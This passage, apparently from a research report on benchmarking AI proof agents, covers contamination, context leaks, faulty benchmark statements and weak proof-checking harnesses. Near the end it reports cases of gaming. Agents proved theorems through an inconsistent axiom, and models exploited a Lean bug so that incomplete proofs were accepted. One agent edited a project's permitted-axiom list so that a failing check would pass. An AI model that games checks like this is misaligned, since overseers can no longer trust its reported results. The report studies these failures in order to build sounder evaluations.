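The curated condition also withholds the earlier lemmas in the same file, which a user would have, so the score is too low. In the comparison of 100 theorems at the start of this section, restoring the statements of those lemmas raised Gemini's score by 24 points. On the full set of 500, Gemini scored only 6.2 points higher with the curated premises than with the full repository.

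### When there is too much context

Putting a whole repository in the prompt can make an agent score below its true ability. For 21 of the VeriSoftBench repositories, the full context averages about 45,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), compared with 5,400 for the curated context. For the other two, it averages 2.9 million, far more than the models could accept. For these, Xin and colleagues included all of the curated context and filled the remaining space with other material from the repository.

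Gemini had every curated premise in both conditions, yet its score on the 119 theorems from these two repositories fell from 17.6 to 10.9 percent when the prompt contained the extra material. A person would not read millions of tokens before starting a proof, and a code agent can open a few files at a time. Part of this drop therefore comes from how the tester presented the repository. But the tester also raised the score by using the human proof to guarantee that the right premises were in the prompt, a guarantee that an agent in real use would not have.

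Additional context can also help. One task asks for a proof of `soundness_to_u32`, and the repository contains an analogous theorem, `soundness_to_u64`. The curated context omits that theorem because the human proof does not cite it. Xin and colleagues suggest that the model could use its proof as a pattern in the full condition. Under their rules, however, the model receives only the theorem's statement, which is a much weaker hint.

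### Withholding the supporting lemmas

The RLMEval benchmark, which tests main theorems from Lean research projects, varies a different part of the context, namely which earlier lemmas the agent may use. Each project has a blueprint, a written plan listing its important results. In easy mode, the agent may use all earlier lemmas of the project. In normal mode, it may use only those in the blueprint, so it must work without the technical lemmas that people added along the way, or prove equivalents itself.

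The best model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, scored 14.7 percent in easy mode and 8.8 percent in normal mode with 128 attempts per theorem. With an informal proof in the prompt, it scored 16.7 and 10.3 percent. These percentages weight the six projects equally. The per-project results that Poiroux and colleagues report without informal proofs correspond to the following counts.

| Project | Auxiliary lemmas, as a share of all the project's theorems | Proved in normal mode | Proved in easy mode |
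|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 72.2% | 5 of 52 | 13 of 52 |
| Testing lower bounds | 83.0% | 13 of 124 | 27 of 124 |
| Prime number theorem | 78.3% | 4 of 99 | 12 of 99 |
| PFR (combinatorics) | 75.3% | 1 of 144 | 7 of 144 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, exponent 3 | 15.9% | 21 of 84 | 19 of 84 |
| Carleson (analysis) | 85.9% | 3 of 110 | 2 of 110 |

In four projects, the model found at least twice as many proofs when it had access to the auxiliary lemmas. The project on exponent 3 has few such lemmas, so access to them could add little. In the Carleson project, the model proved almost nothing with or without them.

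In easy mode, as in ordinary proof regeneration, somebody has already broken the argument into manageable steps. Normal mode is closer to formalising a new result, but it may be too strict because it also removes general-purpose lemmas that a mathematician might have proved long before reaching the theorem.

Another model, KiminaProver, scored 3.6 percent in easy mode when it also had the informal proofs and 4.2 percent without them, a difference that could easily be chance. There are better reasons to suspect that the prompts held some models back. Poiroux and colleagues point out that models trained on self-contained problems may handle a long file badly. Most of their models also had a limit of 4,096 tokens for the prompt and answer together, with up to 1,024 for the answer, which leaves room for only part of a long file.

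### Leaks through retrieval and the workspace

A test can also reveal material that the tester meant to hide.

If a code agent can open the source file, it can read what follows the missing proof unless the harness removes it. A later theorem may be a special case of the target, or its proof may show which form of the target is useful. VeriSoftBench hides the rest of the target's file, but its full condition draws on every other file in the repository, and some of those may build on the target. Although Lean would reject a proof that cited a theorem from an unimported file, the agent could still use the theorem's statement as a hint.

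Many agents search an index of existing theorems and proofs. If the tester built that index from the whole library, it may contain near-duplicates of the test theorems. For example, if the target is `regroup_app` and the index contains `regroup`, the agent can retrieve the proof it needs in another notation. This can happen even if the language model never trained on the library, so a careful training split does not prevent it.

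Deleting a proof from the source file leaves any other copies in place. The agent may still find one in the project's version history, in a second installation of the package, or in a file compiled before the deletion. Files compiled with Tactician are an obvious risk because they store the human tactics. A search index can also reveal the proof indirectly. Sun and colleagues had a language model read existing proofs and write a plan for each, so that the agent could search the plans. If the index included a plan made from the target's own proof, the agent could retrieve a summary of that proof.

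### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard against later material is to restrict retrieval to what is in scope. Sun and colleagues built their index once, from the theorems in CoqStoq, which also supplied their test theorems. The agent could retrieve only lemmas and proofs that were imported and usable at the point of each query. If the filter works, this excludes the target and everything after it. The HOL4 build is a safer way to exclude later theorems because they do not exist when the agent runs.

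A scope filter does not remove near-duplicates that come earlier in the library. *ProofEvolve* describes an audit for these, in a study of whether a language model proves more theorems when it can consult a library of its own earlier proofs. The researchers first used similarity tests to remove duplicates from the Lean Workbook collection. Five language models then compared each of 1,000 test theorems with its 64 nearest neighbours in the library. The models were told to flag a theorem if a neighbour stated nearly the same problem or had a proof that would work if copied. Even after the earlier clean-up, 256 theorems received at least two flags, and the researchers dropped them.

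All five judges agreed on 730 of the 1,000 theorems, but they were all Claude models, so they may make the same mistakes. Requiring three flags to remove a theorem would have left 801 theorems in the test instead of 744.

The model proved 49.5 percent of the 744 theorems without examples, 53.4 percent with eight relevant proofs from the library, and 49.6 percent with eight proofs drawn at random. This suggests that the relevance of the examples caused the gain, since the random examples also made the prompt longer and showed correct Lean syntax.

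The researchers also checked for copying. Over three runs with relevant examples, the model proved 351 theorems that it had failed to prove in the matching run without examples. In 322 of these cases (91.7 percent), the new proof was not an exact copy of any example. This is weaker evidence against copying than it appears. The net gain of 3.9 points was only about 87 proofs over the three runs, so the model must also have lost about 264 proofs that it had found without examples. Many of the 351 successes were therefore probably luck, and the examples may have played no part in them. The check also ignored only differences in comments and spacing, so a copied proof with one renamed variable would have counted as new.

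Whether to remove near-duplicates depends on the purpose of the test. A user who has just proved `mul_left` should be able to expect an assistant to reuse the proof for `mul_right`, but that success should not count towards a claim about reasoning. The tester can serve both purposes by flagging near-duplicates instead of removing them, and reporting the pass rate with and without them.

Kan and colleagues cut the agent off from the network and the version history, which blocks two of the main routes to leftover copies of the deleted proofs. The tester should also delete all compiled files, rebuild the project from the edited sources, and then search the workspace for distinctive lines of the deleted proofs. Logging every file the agent opens and every item it retrieves lets the tester check suspicious successes afterwards.

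## When the model has already read the library

A split keeps test proofs away from an agent only if the agent learns only from the training set. Code agents break this condition because they run on language models trained on vast amounts of public text, including code. Rocq packages, Mathlib and the Archive of Formal Proofs are public, so a model's training text may contain the test proofs, and the tester cannot remove them.

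The same text may contain other versions of those proofs. Packages have old releases and copies in other repositories. The Lean community finished translating Mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4 in 2023, so many of its proofs exist in both languages. Famous theorems often have formal proofs in several proof assistants. For example, one Lean project in the RLMEval benchmark formalises the prime number theorem, which researchers had already proved in Isabelle in 2004.

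Testers usually can't find out what a model was trained on, because companies seldom disclose their training data. Poiroux and colleagues could rule out contamination for only one of the five models they tested on RLMEval. The same uncertainty applies to the strongest results so far. Kan and colleagues' agent proved every lemma in the core of Iris, but the human proofs of most of that material had already been online for years.

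### What a model can remember

The theorem `length_nil` from the toy library states that adding an empty list to the end of a list does not change its length. Training could help a model with this theorem in several ways:

- Verbatim recall: the model has read the human proof and reproduces it.
- Recall of the proof idea: the model has read a Lean proof or a textbook proof of the same fact. It knows that lengths add up and that the empty list contributes zero, but it still has to find the right Rocq lemmas and write the script.
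- Familiarity with the definitions: the model has never met the theorem, but it knows how Rocq defines lists and what the standard lemmas are called.

Verbatim recall of a proof is the only kind of recall that clearly isn't proving. Human experts routinely rely on remembered ideas and familiar definitions. Whether an agent should get credit for doing the same depends on what it is for. Remembering textbook proofs helps an agent formalise a textbook, but not prove an unpublished theorem. Similarly, knowing Mathlib well helps much more in a project that builds on Mathlib than in one that starts from its own definitions.

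Suppose an agent would prove a share s of the test theorems without remembering their proofs, and can recall a working proof for a share r of the rest. Then

pass rate = s + r(1 − s).

A pass rate of 90 percent could mean that s is 0.9 and the agent recalls nothing, or that s is 0.5 and the agent recalls proofs for 80 percent of the theorems it could not otherwise prove. A low pass rate leaves less room for recall. The best model in RLMEval's easy mode proved 14.7 percent of the theorems, so both s and r were at most 0.147. Poiroux and colleagues point out that contamination would make even this low score an overestimate of the model's ability.

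### Training from scratch

The most thorough remedy is to avoid pretrained models. Blaauwbroek and colleagues trained all their models from scratch, including their language model, partly because they saw a strong risk that pretraining data would contain their test theorems. They also wanted a fair comparison with Graph2Tac, and they wanted models that an ordinary Rocq user could run.

With this approach, the split works as intended because the researchers know everything the model was trained on. But the result applies only to models trained this way, and Blaauwbroek and colleagues acknowledge that larger pretrained models may have abilities that theirs lack. No tester could retrain the model behind a current code agent, and an agent without a pretrained model would be a different and much weaker system.

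Hu, Zhu and Welleck (2024) write in *miniCTX* that Graph2Tac tests whether an agent can cope with an unfamiliar project, but that researchers cannot apply its methods to a pretrained model without risking contamination. They instead keep the pretrained model and choose theorems too new to be in its training data.

### Theorems newer than the model

The miniCTX benchmark has 762 Lean theorems, half for validation and half for testing. Some come from projects that began in late 2023 or 2024. Others are recent additions to older libraries, such as 100 theorems added to Mathlib from March 2024 onwards. The researchers found these by looking for changes to Mathlib that only added new theorems.

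Hu and colleagues distinguish three levels of novelty. A test of theorem-level generalisation requires only that the proof is absent from the training data. The context level also requires the surrounding code to be absent, and the project level requires the entire repository to be absent. A new Mathlib theorem meets only the theorem-level requirement, because the model cannot recall the Mathlib proof verbatim but may know every definition in the statement. With a new project, the model has not seen the project's own definitions either.

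With eight attempts per theorem, GPT-4o proved 11.7 percent of the miniCTX test theorems from the statement alone and 27.1 percent when it was also given the preceding part of the file. The improvement came from information first provided during the test, including other people's proofs. In one file about entropy, GPT-4o proved 22.4 percent of the theorems when given the earlier definitions and lemma statements, and 34.1 percent when also given the earlier proofs. A model tested on recent theorems can't copy their proofs from memory, but it can still copy from earlier proofs in the file.

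A theorem may also be formalized long after it was first proved. Even if a model's training data excludes the new Lean project on the prime number theorem, it may include many textbook proofs and the formal proof in Isabelle. Testing on recent code therefore does little to prevent a model from recalling the ideas of a proof unless the mathematics is also recent.

Tests of this kind go out of date as new models are released. The six projects in RLMEval began between October 2023 and March 2024. Llemma, the only model for which Poiroux and colleagues could rule out contamination, came out before any of them, but every leading model of 2026 is newer than all six. Poiroux and colleagues plan yearly versions with more recent projects, and Hu and colleagues plan similar updates to miniCTX. Each update changes the theorems, so a lower score on a new version could mean less contamination or harder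 theorems. Running an older model on both versions would help to distinguish the two.

A private test set, made of theorems from an unpublished project and kept off the web, stays useful for longer. The model cannot recall the human proofs verbatim, though it may still know the mathematics. But outsiders cannot check the statements for errors or judge how representative they are. If the model runs on its developer's servers, each test also sends the theorems to the developer, so the tester needs an assurance that the developer will not train on them.

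### The Parcas test

Zhou and colleagues tested several code agents on Parcas, a Rocq project for reasoning about the running time of parallel programs. Its author first uploaded it on 29 May 2026, five weeks after the release of DeepSeek-v4-flash, the language model used in the test. They drew 100 theorems at random and ran each agent ten times on every theorem. They had already done the same with 100 theorems from CoqStoq, whose projects are older.

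| Agent | CoqStoq, pass@10 | Parcas, pass@10 | CoqStoq, single runs | Parcas, single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIN (the researchers' own) | 94% | 98% | 89.8% | 93.3% |
| Claude Code | 93% | 94% | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| OpenCode | 91% | 98% | 86.3% | 90.1% |

All three agents did slightly better on Parcas, the new project, than on CoqStoq. This is strong evidence that they can prove most theorems in a real Rocq project without having read its proofs. If their CoqStoq scores had depended mainly on verbatim recall, we would expect much lower scores on Parcas.

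The test does not measure how much recall contributed to the CoqStoq scores. RAIN scored 89.8 percent there in a single run. By the formula above, an agent that recalls nothing could get this score, but so could one that would prove 80 percent of the theorems unaided and recalls proofs for about half of the rest. To distinguish these cases, we would need RAIN's CoqStoq score without recall. We can use its Parcas score for this only if the two samples are equally difficult.

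Even a modest difference in proof length between the samples could hide a drop in score. In a second set of RAIN runs on the same CoqStoq sample, 95.7 percent of runs succeeded on theorems whose human proofs had at most thirty steps, but only 51.8 percent succeeded on the 11 theorems with longer proofs. Without those 11, RAIN's overall score would have been almost five points higher. That is more than the gap between RAIN's two single-run scores in the table, so a Parcas sample with fewer long proofs could have made up for the loss of some recalled proofs.

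On Parcas, the researchers also lifted their usual restriction and let RAIN read the source code of the packages the project depends on. The extra access may have raised its score there.

RAIN's failures on CoqStoq are some evidence that the model did not rely heavily on recall. In the second set of runs, it proved 95 of the 100 theorems at least once, and the other five all came from the formal proof of the four-colour theorem. That proof has been public for many years, so the model has probably had more chances to read it than most Rocq code. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to the project's compact and specialised proof style. Access to a proof during training evidently does not ensure that a model can reproduce it, although the model may still have recalled shorter proofs elsewhere.

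Parcas does not rule out the other kinds of memorization. Zhou and colleagues note that the model may have learned general proof patterns from older projects. Parcas is a separation logic, a system for reasoning about programs that use memory, and Rocq users have published several such logics. A user who plans to write another one would benefit from the model's familiarity with them, so the test should include it.

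### Changing the names

Another approach keeps the old theorems but disguises them. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, did this in a 68-problem test based on the Natural Number Game, an introductory Lean course that builds up arithmetic from a few axioms. Li replaced characters at random in the names of all definitions, operators, axioms and theorems. Such a change might turn the toy theorem `mul_right`, which states `m * (n + 0) = m * n`, into `xq7`, which states `m ⋄ (n ⊕ w) = m ⋄ n`.

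A noise level λ between 0 and 1 sets the chance of replacing each character:

P = λ^2.5.

The names are unchanged at λ = 0. About 2 percent of characters change at 0.2, about 28 percent at 0.6, and all of them at 1. The program also inserts and deletes some characters. Li tested five models at six noise levels and gave each model five attempts per problem at each level. The prompt contained the renamed axioms, the earlier theorems and a list of permitted tactics, and the model had to write a complete proof without feedback from Lean.

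| Model | p-value for accuracy | Significant change in accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0001 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 0.024 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 0.086 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.157 | No |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 0.308 | No |

The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large between noise levels if the noise had no effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o became less accurate, and all five models took significantly longer to answer. Li concludes that the other three models kept the same accuracy and can reason without familiar names.

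That conclusion is stronger than the statistics support. A non-significant result does not show that the effect is zero, and with only five runs per level, GPT-5's p-value of 0.086 is compatible with a real fall. The test also checks for any difference between the six levels, so it is not especially good at detecting a steady decline. A better report would give the size of each model's fall with a margin of error.

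A drop in performance after renaming doesn't prove that the model had been reciting proofs either, because names carry information that any user would have. A person who reads `add_comm` can guess that the lemma concerns the order of addition, and would also work more slowly if it were called `xq7`. Random strings are probably also harder for a language model to read and copy correctly, which could explain some of the errors and delays.

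Renaming also leaves the structure intact, so a model could recognise an operation with a zero and a successor as addition and recall the proof. Li lists this as the main limitation, but adds that no model translated the new names back or mentioned the standard axioms. This is weak reassurance, since a model can use a familiar pattern without mentioning it.

A small change of wording can hide contamination. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports signs that four language models had memorised text from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems in ordinary language. After a minimal change to the wording, the contamination score was 0.0 percent for every model, although the models themselves were the same. A measure that depends on exact text can fall to zero while the model still remembers how to solve the problem, and the same could happen with a renamed theorem.

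### Changing the definitions

*TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by changing the definitions as well as the names. Its 150 exercises come from the Lean companion to Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*, which constructs its own natural numbers, sets and real numbers with only some help from Mathlib. A language model restated each exercise with Mathlib's standard definitions, and people trained in analysis and Lean checked the translations. They rated 108 translations fully equivalent to the originals and 31 nearly equivalent, and rewrote the other 11.

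| Model | Attempts | Tao's definitions | Mathlib's definitions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 49.3% | 72.7% | 23.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 37.3% | 70.7% | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 41.3% | 69.3% | 28.0 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 22.0% | 50.0% | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 52.0% | 64.7% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 46.0% | 60.7% | 14.7 |
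| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 47.3% | 70.0% | 22.7 |

The first four models specialise in Lean proofs, and the others are general-purpose. With Tao's definitions, GPT-5.1 did better in eight attempts than any specialised model did in 128, although three of the specialised models beat it with Mathlib's definitions. Specialised training seems to have made those models better at using Mathlib without helping them as much elsewhere.

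The difference depends on how many of Tao's definitions an exercise needs. For the 35 exercises that need none, the average scores were 67.1 percent in Tao's version and 68.1 percent in Mathlib's. For the 34 that need ten or more, they were 6.4 and 53.4 percent.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the models generalise poorly to new definitions, and that difficulty is not the main cause. But equivalent statements can differ in how hard they are to prove. The Tao version supplies what Lean needs to accept the statement, while the Mathlib version comes with the library's lemmas and the automation that uses them.

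One exercise is to prove backwards induction: if P(m + 1) always implies P(m), and P(n) holds, then P(m) holds for every m up to n. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved it in 64 of 128 attempts with Mathlib's definitions and in none with Tao's. Tao's version defines a new type of natural number, with its own addition and order, and the prover has to prove basic facts about these before it can carry out the argument. Tao's version would also be more work for a person who had never seen either library.

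A new definition can make a proof easier. Another exercise states that a function squeezed between two others with the same limit has that limit too. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved it in 2 of 128 attempts with Tao's explicit definition of a limit, but never with Mathlib's more abstract one.

A tester could separate the effect of unfamiliar definitions from that of missing lemmas by giving the agent everything the textbook proves before each exercise. Tao's companion is a public repository, so newer models may have been trained on its definitions and other people's solutions. Even a perfectly matched pair of versions would mostly measure familiarity with the definitions. The Mathlib versions were new translations, so the models' success on them is no evidence that they had memorised those proofs.

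### Looking for copied proofs

A tester can also leave the theorems unchanged and compare the agent's proofs with the human ones. A long proof that repeats the author's arbitrary choices, such as unusual hypothesis names or an unnecessary detour, is good evidence of verbatim recall. A short match is weak evidence, because most agents would prove `mul_right` by rewriting with `add_0` whether or not they had read the original.

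An agent may have remembered the idea of a proof even if its own version differs from the original. Poiroux and colleagues found that nearly all of their models' successful proofs were longer than the human proofs of the same theorems. The models are therefore unlikely to have recited whole proofs in this test, but they could still have recalled a key step and written a longer proof around it.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a more direct test for informal mathematics. The researchers showed a model the beginning of a benchmark question and checked whether it could supply the rest, counting exact matches and measuring partial overlap with the original wording. The Qwen2.5 models showed strong signs of having memorised several well-known benchmarks, and they answered many questions correctly after reading only part of them.

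A tester could do the same with formal proofs by giving the model the first half of a human script and asking it to continue. Some continuations are easy to guess, so the test needs similar proofs that are newer than the model as a control. If the model reproduces old proofs much more often than new ones, it has probably read the old ones. It may still have proved the theorems without using that memory, and a model that fails to continue a script may remember the idea of the proof.

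### Theorems that no one has written down

Software can generate new statements to prove, such as verification conditions. A tool derives these logical statements from a program and a description of what the program should do. If all of a program's verification conditions are true, the program meets the description. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (Xu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 such statements in Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. Half come from C code, including parts of the Linux kernel, and half from small programs that implement algorithms and data structures.

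The source projects already contain enough hints for automatic provers to succeed. To make the statements harder to prove, the researchers deleted three kinds of hints: intermediate claims, auxiliary lemmas, and instructions to apply a lemma. On a set of standard examples, this reduced the success rate of the strongest automatic method from about 99 to 62 percent.

Xu and colleagues argue that their benchmark is largely free of contamination, even though the programs and hints are public. They give three reasons. Verification tools normally generate the benchmark's statements without saving them. Existing automatic provers cannot prove most of the statements without the hints, so no proofs of those existed for a model to read. Finally, the original projects record which automatic prover succeeded but not its proof, and the researchers looked for leaked proofs and found none.

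This is a convincing argument against verbatim recall, because a model cannot recite a proof that has never existed and is unlikely to have seen the exact statement. It is much weaker against recall of ideas, because the deleted hints are public. They include the lemmas and intermediate claims that make the proof manageable, and for one linked-list library they total about 600 lines. A model that has read the annotated program could reconstruct a deleted lemma and use it.

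There is little sign in the published tests that having seen the library helped the models. The best language-model system proved 11.5 percent of the Isabelle statements in eight attempts, while Sledgehammer, Isabelle's hammer, proved 18 percent. But more than 24 percent of the Isabelle proofs the models generated contained syntax errors, so a model might have remembered a useful lemma and still failed to write it correctly. A stronger agent could benefit more from the same memory.

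A benchmark that avoids old proofs also loses a library's guarantee that every test statement is provable. The original conditions passed their projects' checks, but Xu and colleagues warn that a bug in the verification or translation software could have made some of the new statements unprovable.

### What a matched comparison would need

A comparison of old and new theorems should match the two groups as closely as possible in subject, proof length and number of dependencies, and the agent should have the same tools and budget for both. Each group should include several projects, because pass rates vary so much between projects. Theorems added to the same project before and after the model's training would match even more closely in style and definitions, although later additions to a mature library may be more specialised.

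Matching will never be perfect, so the tester also needs a control agent that was trained on neither group, such as an older language model. In the following invented example, the new theorems are harder for both models.

| Model | Old theorems | New theorems | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent model, which may have read the old proofs | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Older model, which has read neither group | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

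The older model's 10-point fall cannot come from lost recall, so only the extra 5 points in the recent model's fall suggest that recall had helped. This estimate assumes that the greater difficulty would lower both models' scores by the same number of points. A much stronger model might lose fewer, in which case recall would account for more of its fall.

An experiment that deliberately contaminates a model would avoid this assumption. The tester would take a model with public weights and a project newer than the model, then train one copy of the model further on the project's human proofs. A second copy would get the same amount of training on an unrelated project. Any consistent difference between their pass rates on the first project would come from the choice of training text.

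Training further copies of the model on different material could separate the kinds of memory. One copy could be trained on translations of the proofs into another proof assistant, which would reveal the ideas but not the scripts, and another on the project's definitions alone. Short, concentrated training would probably leave a stronger memory than encountering the same proofs among trillions of words of pretraining text, so the measured effects would be closer to an upper limit than to a typical value.

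## What counts as a proof

The fourth premise behind a pass rate is that every recorded success is a complete proof of the theorem the agent was given. A proof recalled from training is still a proof, but a harness can also record a success when the agent has left a gap or proved a different theorem. Kernel acceptance establishes only part of this premise.

### What the kernel guarantees

For every finished proof, the kernel checks a claim of the form

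A ⊢ t : S.

Here S is the formal statement, t is the proof term, and A is the set of axioms that t relies on. An axiom is a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof. If the kernel has no bugs, its approval means that S follows from A. The harness has to establish three more things:

- S is the statement that the tester set.
- No part of the proof is missing.
- The axioms in A are legitimate.

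An incomplete proof can compile, because Rocq's `Admitted` and Lean's `sorry` turn a missing proof into an axiom. *SorryDB* (2026), a test built from unfinished proofs in real Lean projects, therefore also checks that the number of `sorry`s has fallen by exactly one and that the remaining ones have the same goals as before. Those checks alone would still accept a proof that cites another unfinished lemma in the same project.

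Proof regeneration can also introduce temporary axioms. If the tester removes many proofs at once, each of those theorems serves as an axiom while the agent works. Restoring the human proofs of the other theorems before the final check eliminates these axioms, so any remaining gap is in the agent's proof.

Which axioms are legitimate depends on the proof assistant. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists three standard axioms that a proof may safely use. Rocq has no such fixed list. Some of its packages assume that every statement is either true or false, and others declare their own axioms.

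### The axiom in the tlc package

One of the Graph2Tac test packages, tlc, contains this line:

```
Axiom skip_axiom : False.
```

Every statement follows from `False`, the proposition that has no proof. An author can therefore assume `False` as an axiom to skip a difficult step temporarily and continue with the rest of the proof. But the axiom also makes the package inconsistent, so every statement in it has a proof that the kernel will accept.

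After running their benchmarks, Blaauwbroek and colleagues discovered that three test packages had inconsistent axioms. In the haskell package, an unfinished definition called `undefined` is treated as a value of any type. In Rocq, a proof is a value whose type is the theorem's statement, so `undefined` can serve as a proof of anything. In the hott package, an axiom provides an element of a type that by definition has none.

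The researchers counted how often each agent had used one of these axioms to prove a test theorem within five minutes.

| Agent | tlc | haskell | hott |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph2Tac | 192 (38.4%) | 3 (1.7%) | 9 (1.8%) |
| Graph2Tac with names | 5 (1.0%) | 8 (4.6%) | none listed |
| Graph2Tac without its component for new definitions | 25 (5.0%) | 13 (7.5%) | none listed |
| Online nearest neighbour | none listed | none listed | 2 (0.4%) |

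The first two agents have almost the same design, except that the second also reads the name of each definition. The agent without names did far better on the 500 tlc theorems, mostly because of the axiom, so the scores alone could mislead a reader into thinking that names make the agent much worse. If proofs that use the axiom count as failures, the agent without names loses 192 successes and the other loses 5, so any lead of fewer than 187 theorems becomes a deficit.

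Names seem to have helped with at least one tlc theorem. The package has two functions called `length`, one returning an integer and the other a natural number. A theorem about the first has a short proof that cites the theorem of the same name about the second. The agent with names found a similar proof, but the agent without names did not.

Counting all 192 proofs as failures is too harsh, because the search stops at the first proof and might have found a genuine one if it had continued. If an agent proves s of N theorems and uses the axiom in a of those proofs, its pass rate without the axiom would be at least (s − a)/N. The rate would probably be below s/N, although blocking the axiom would free some search time for other steps.

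Blaauwbroek and colleagues also compared the agents on only those tlc theorems that no agent had proved from an inconsistent axiom. Their counts imply that between 278 and 308 of the 500 theorems remained. This comparison treats the agents equally, but the remaining theorems may be easier or harder than those removed. Rerunning the agents with the axiom blocked would give a clearer comparison.

The study's main results exclude tlc because of the axiom but include the haskell package, where the axiom helped Graph2Tac more without its component for new definitions than with it. If this affected the comparison between the two versions, it made the component look slightly less useful than it is.

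The agent without names used `skip_axiom` much more than the agent with names. One likely reason is that a training package, quickchick, has an axiom of exactly the same form, called `ignore_generator_proofs`. The agent without names represents a new definition by its structure alone, so definitions with the same structure get the same representation. If it learned from quickchick's proofs to use that axiom, it would tend to use `skip_axiom` in the same way, whereas the agent with names can tell the two axioms apart.

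A library is exposed to this problem even if none of its finished proofs use the axiom. As long as the axiom is declared in the global context, an agent can select it like any other lemma. A human reader can guess from the name `skip_axiom` that it is a development tool, but formally it has the same status as an axiom used throughout the library.

Some common checks would miss the problem. Replaying the human proofs won't expose the axiom if those proofs don't use it. The harness in Zhou and colleagues' 2026 Rocq tests rejects an agent's work if it adds axioms to the project, but `skip_axiom` was already there. *MathlibLemma* (2026), which tests language models on new Lean lemmas, likewise screens only the model's code, not the library it imports.

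For Mathlib this is a reasonable shortcut, because people review every contribution. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a public record of Lean users' conversations, Yury Kudryashov said that reviewers would certainly decline a contribution that declared an axiom. There is no such assurance for an arbitrary Rocq package, so the tester should list its axioms before the test.

### An audit of Lean benchmarks

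The statements themselves can also be faulty. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five Lean test sets: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. These sets consist of competition and textbook problems that people or language models have translated into Lean, and none is an existing library. Several exist in competing versions, so the audit covered 13 versions with 10,318 problems.

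The automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 came with a machine-checkable certificate that the problem was defective, such as a counterexample to the statement or a proof that its hypotheses contradict each other. ProverBench accounts for 208 of the certified findings. It is also the only one of the five benchmarks where the checkers found unsound axioms (199).

The larger figure is not a count of defective problems, because the versions overlap, one problem can trigger several warnings, and many warnings are false alarms. For example, a checker flags a division if it can't prove automatically that the divisor is nonzero, even when another part of the problem guarantees this. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues had a language model review the warnings for ProverBench, it dismissed 35 percent of them and kept every confirmed defect.

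A FormalMath problem shows how a small slip in translation can make a true statement false. It concerns two sets of numbers:

M = {a² + 1 : a = 1, 2, 3, …}

N = {b² − 4b + 5 : b = 1, 2, 3, …}

The task is to show that N contains all of M and at least one further number. In ordinary arithmetic this is true, since b = a + 2 turns N's formula into M's, and b = 2 gives the extra number 1. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, for which Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. b² − 4b is therefore never below 0, so every element of N is at least 5. Since 2 is in M but not in N, the statement is false and no agent can prove it.

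To measure the effect of such errors, the researchers corrected 20 unprovable problems from four of the test sets. Two specialised provers had solved none of the originals. On the corrected versions, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. The sample is small, but unprovable problems can only lower a score.

Other corrections lowered the scores. Dropping a hypothesis in translation often makes a statement false, but dropping part of the task makes it easier. One problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where equality holds, and a common version in miniF2F omits the equality cases. ProofNet had a number of such weakened statements, and provers scored lower after people repaired them. Within one test set, the two kinds of error can partly cancel in their effect on the score.

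Translation errors are mostly not a problem for library theorems. Proof regeneration uses the library's own formal statement, so there is no informal problem to misrepresent, and the human proof guarantees that the statement is provable. A library author may have formalised a concept badly, but the agent still has a well-defined theorem to prove. The theorem's hypotheses could contradict each other without anyone noticing, although this is unlikely for a lemma that later proofs apply.

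The audit's other concerns apply to both kinds of test. Inconsistent axioms occurred in ProverBench and the Graph2Tac packages. Both kinds can also go out of date as proof assistants change, and both need a harness that accepts only valid proofs.

### How a harness accepts too much

**Unfinished proofs.** Before version 4.20.0, Lean had a bug that could make it report success even though a proof had a gap and the theorem had never reached the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues identify at least three successes claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that depended on this bug, one in miniF2F and two in PutnamBench, another set of competition problems. Rewarding a model for every accepted proof can train it to repeat whatever triggers such a bug, even if nobody intended this to happen.

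**Trust in the compiler.** Lean can settle some goals by running compiled code and accepting the answer. This is often much faster than calculating in the kernel, but the proof then depends on the compiler and on library code that the kernel does not check. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying a nonsensical proof of that theorem as correct. The error was in a low-level text-handling function, not in the kernel, and Lean's developers have since corrected it.

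An agent that can edit the project can also declare an axiom, or change the software that looks for axioms. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports a case of the second kind in a large Lean project written by agents. The project kept lists of the axioms its theorems could use. When one check failed, an agent added unfinished proofs to the permitted list to make the check pass. An audit detected the change 14 minutes later, and the list was then restored and the missing proof completed. This was the only recorded case in the project, but it shows that the final check has to run on files the agent cannot edit.

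**Altered statements.** Zhou and colleagues save the theorem's statement before the agent starts and compare it with the statement afterwards. This catches direct edits, but the agent can also change what the statement means without touching its text, by changing a definition or notation that the statement uses. A reliable comparison has to include everything the statement depends on.

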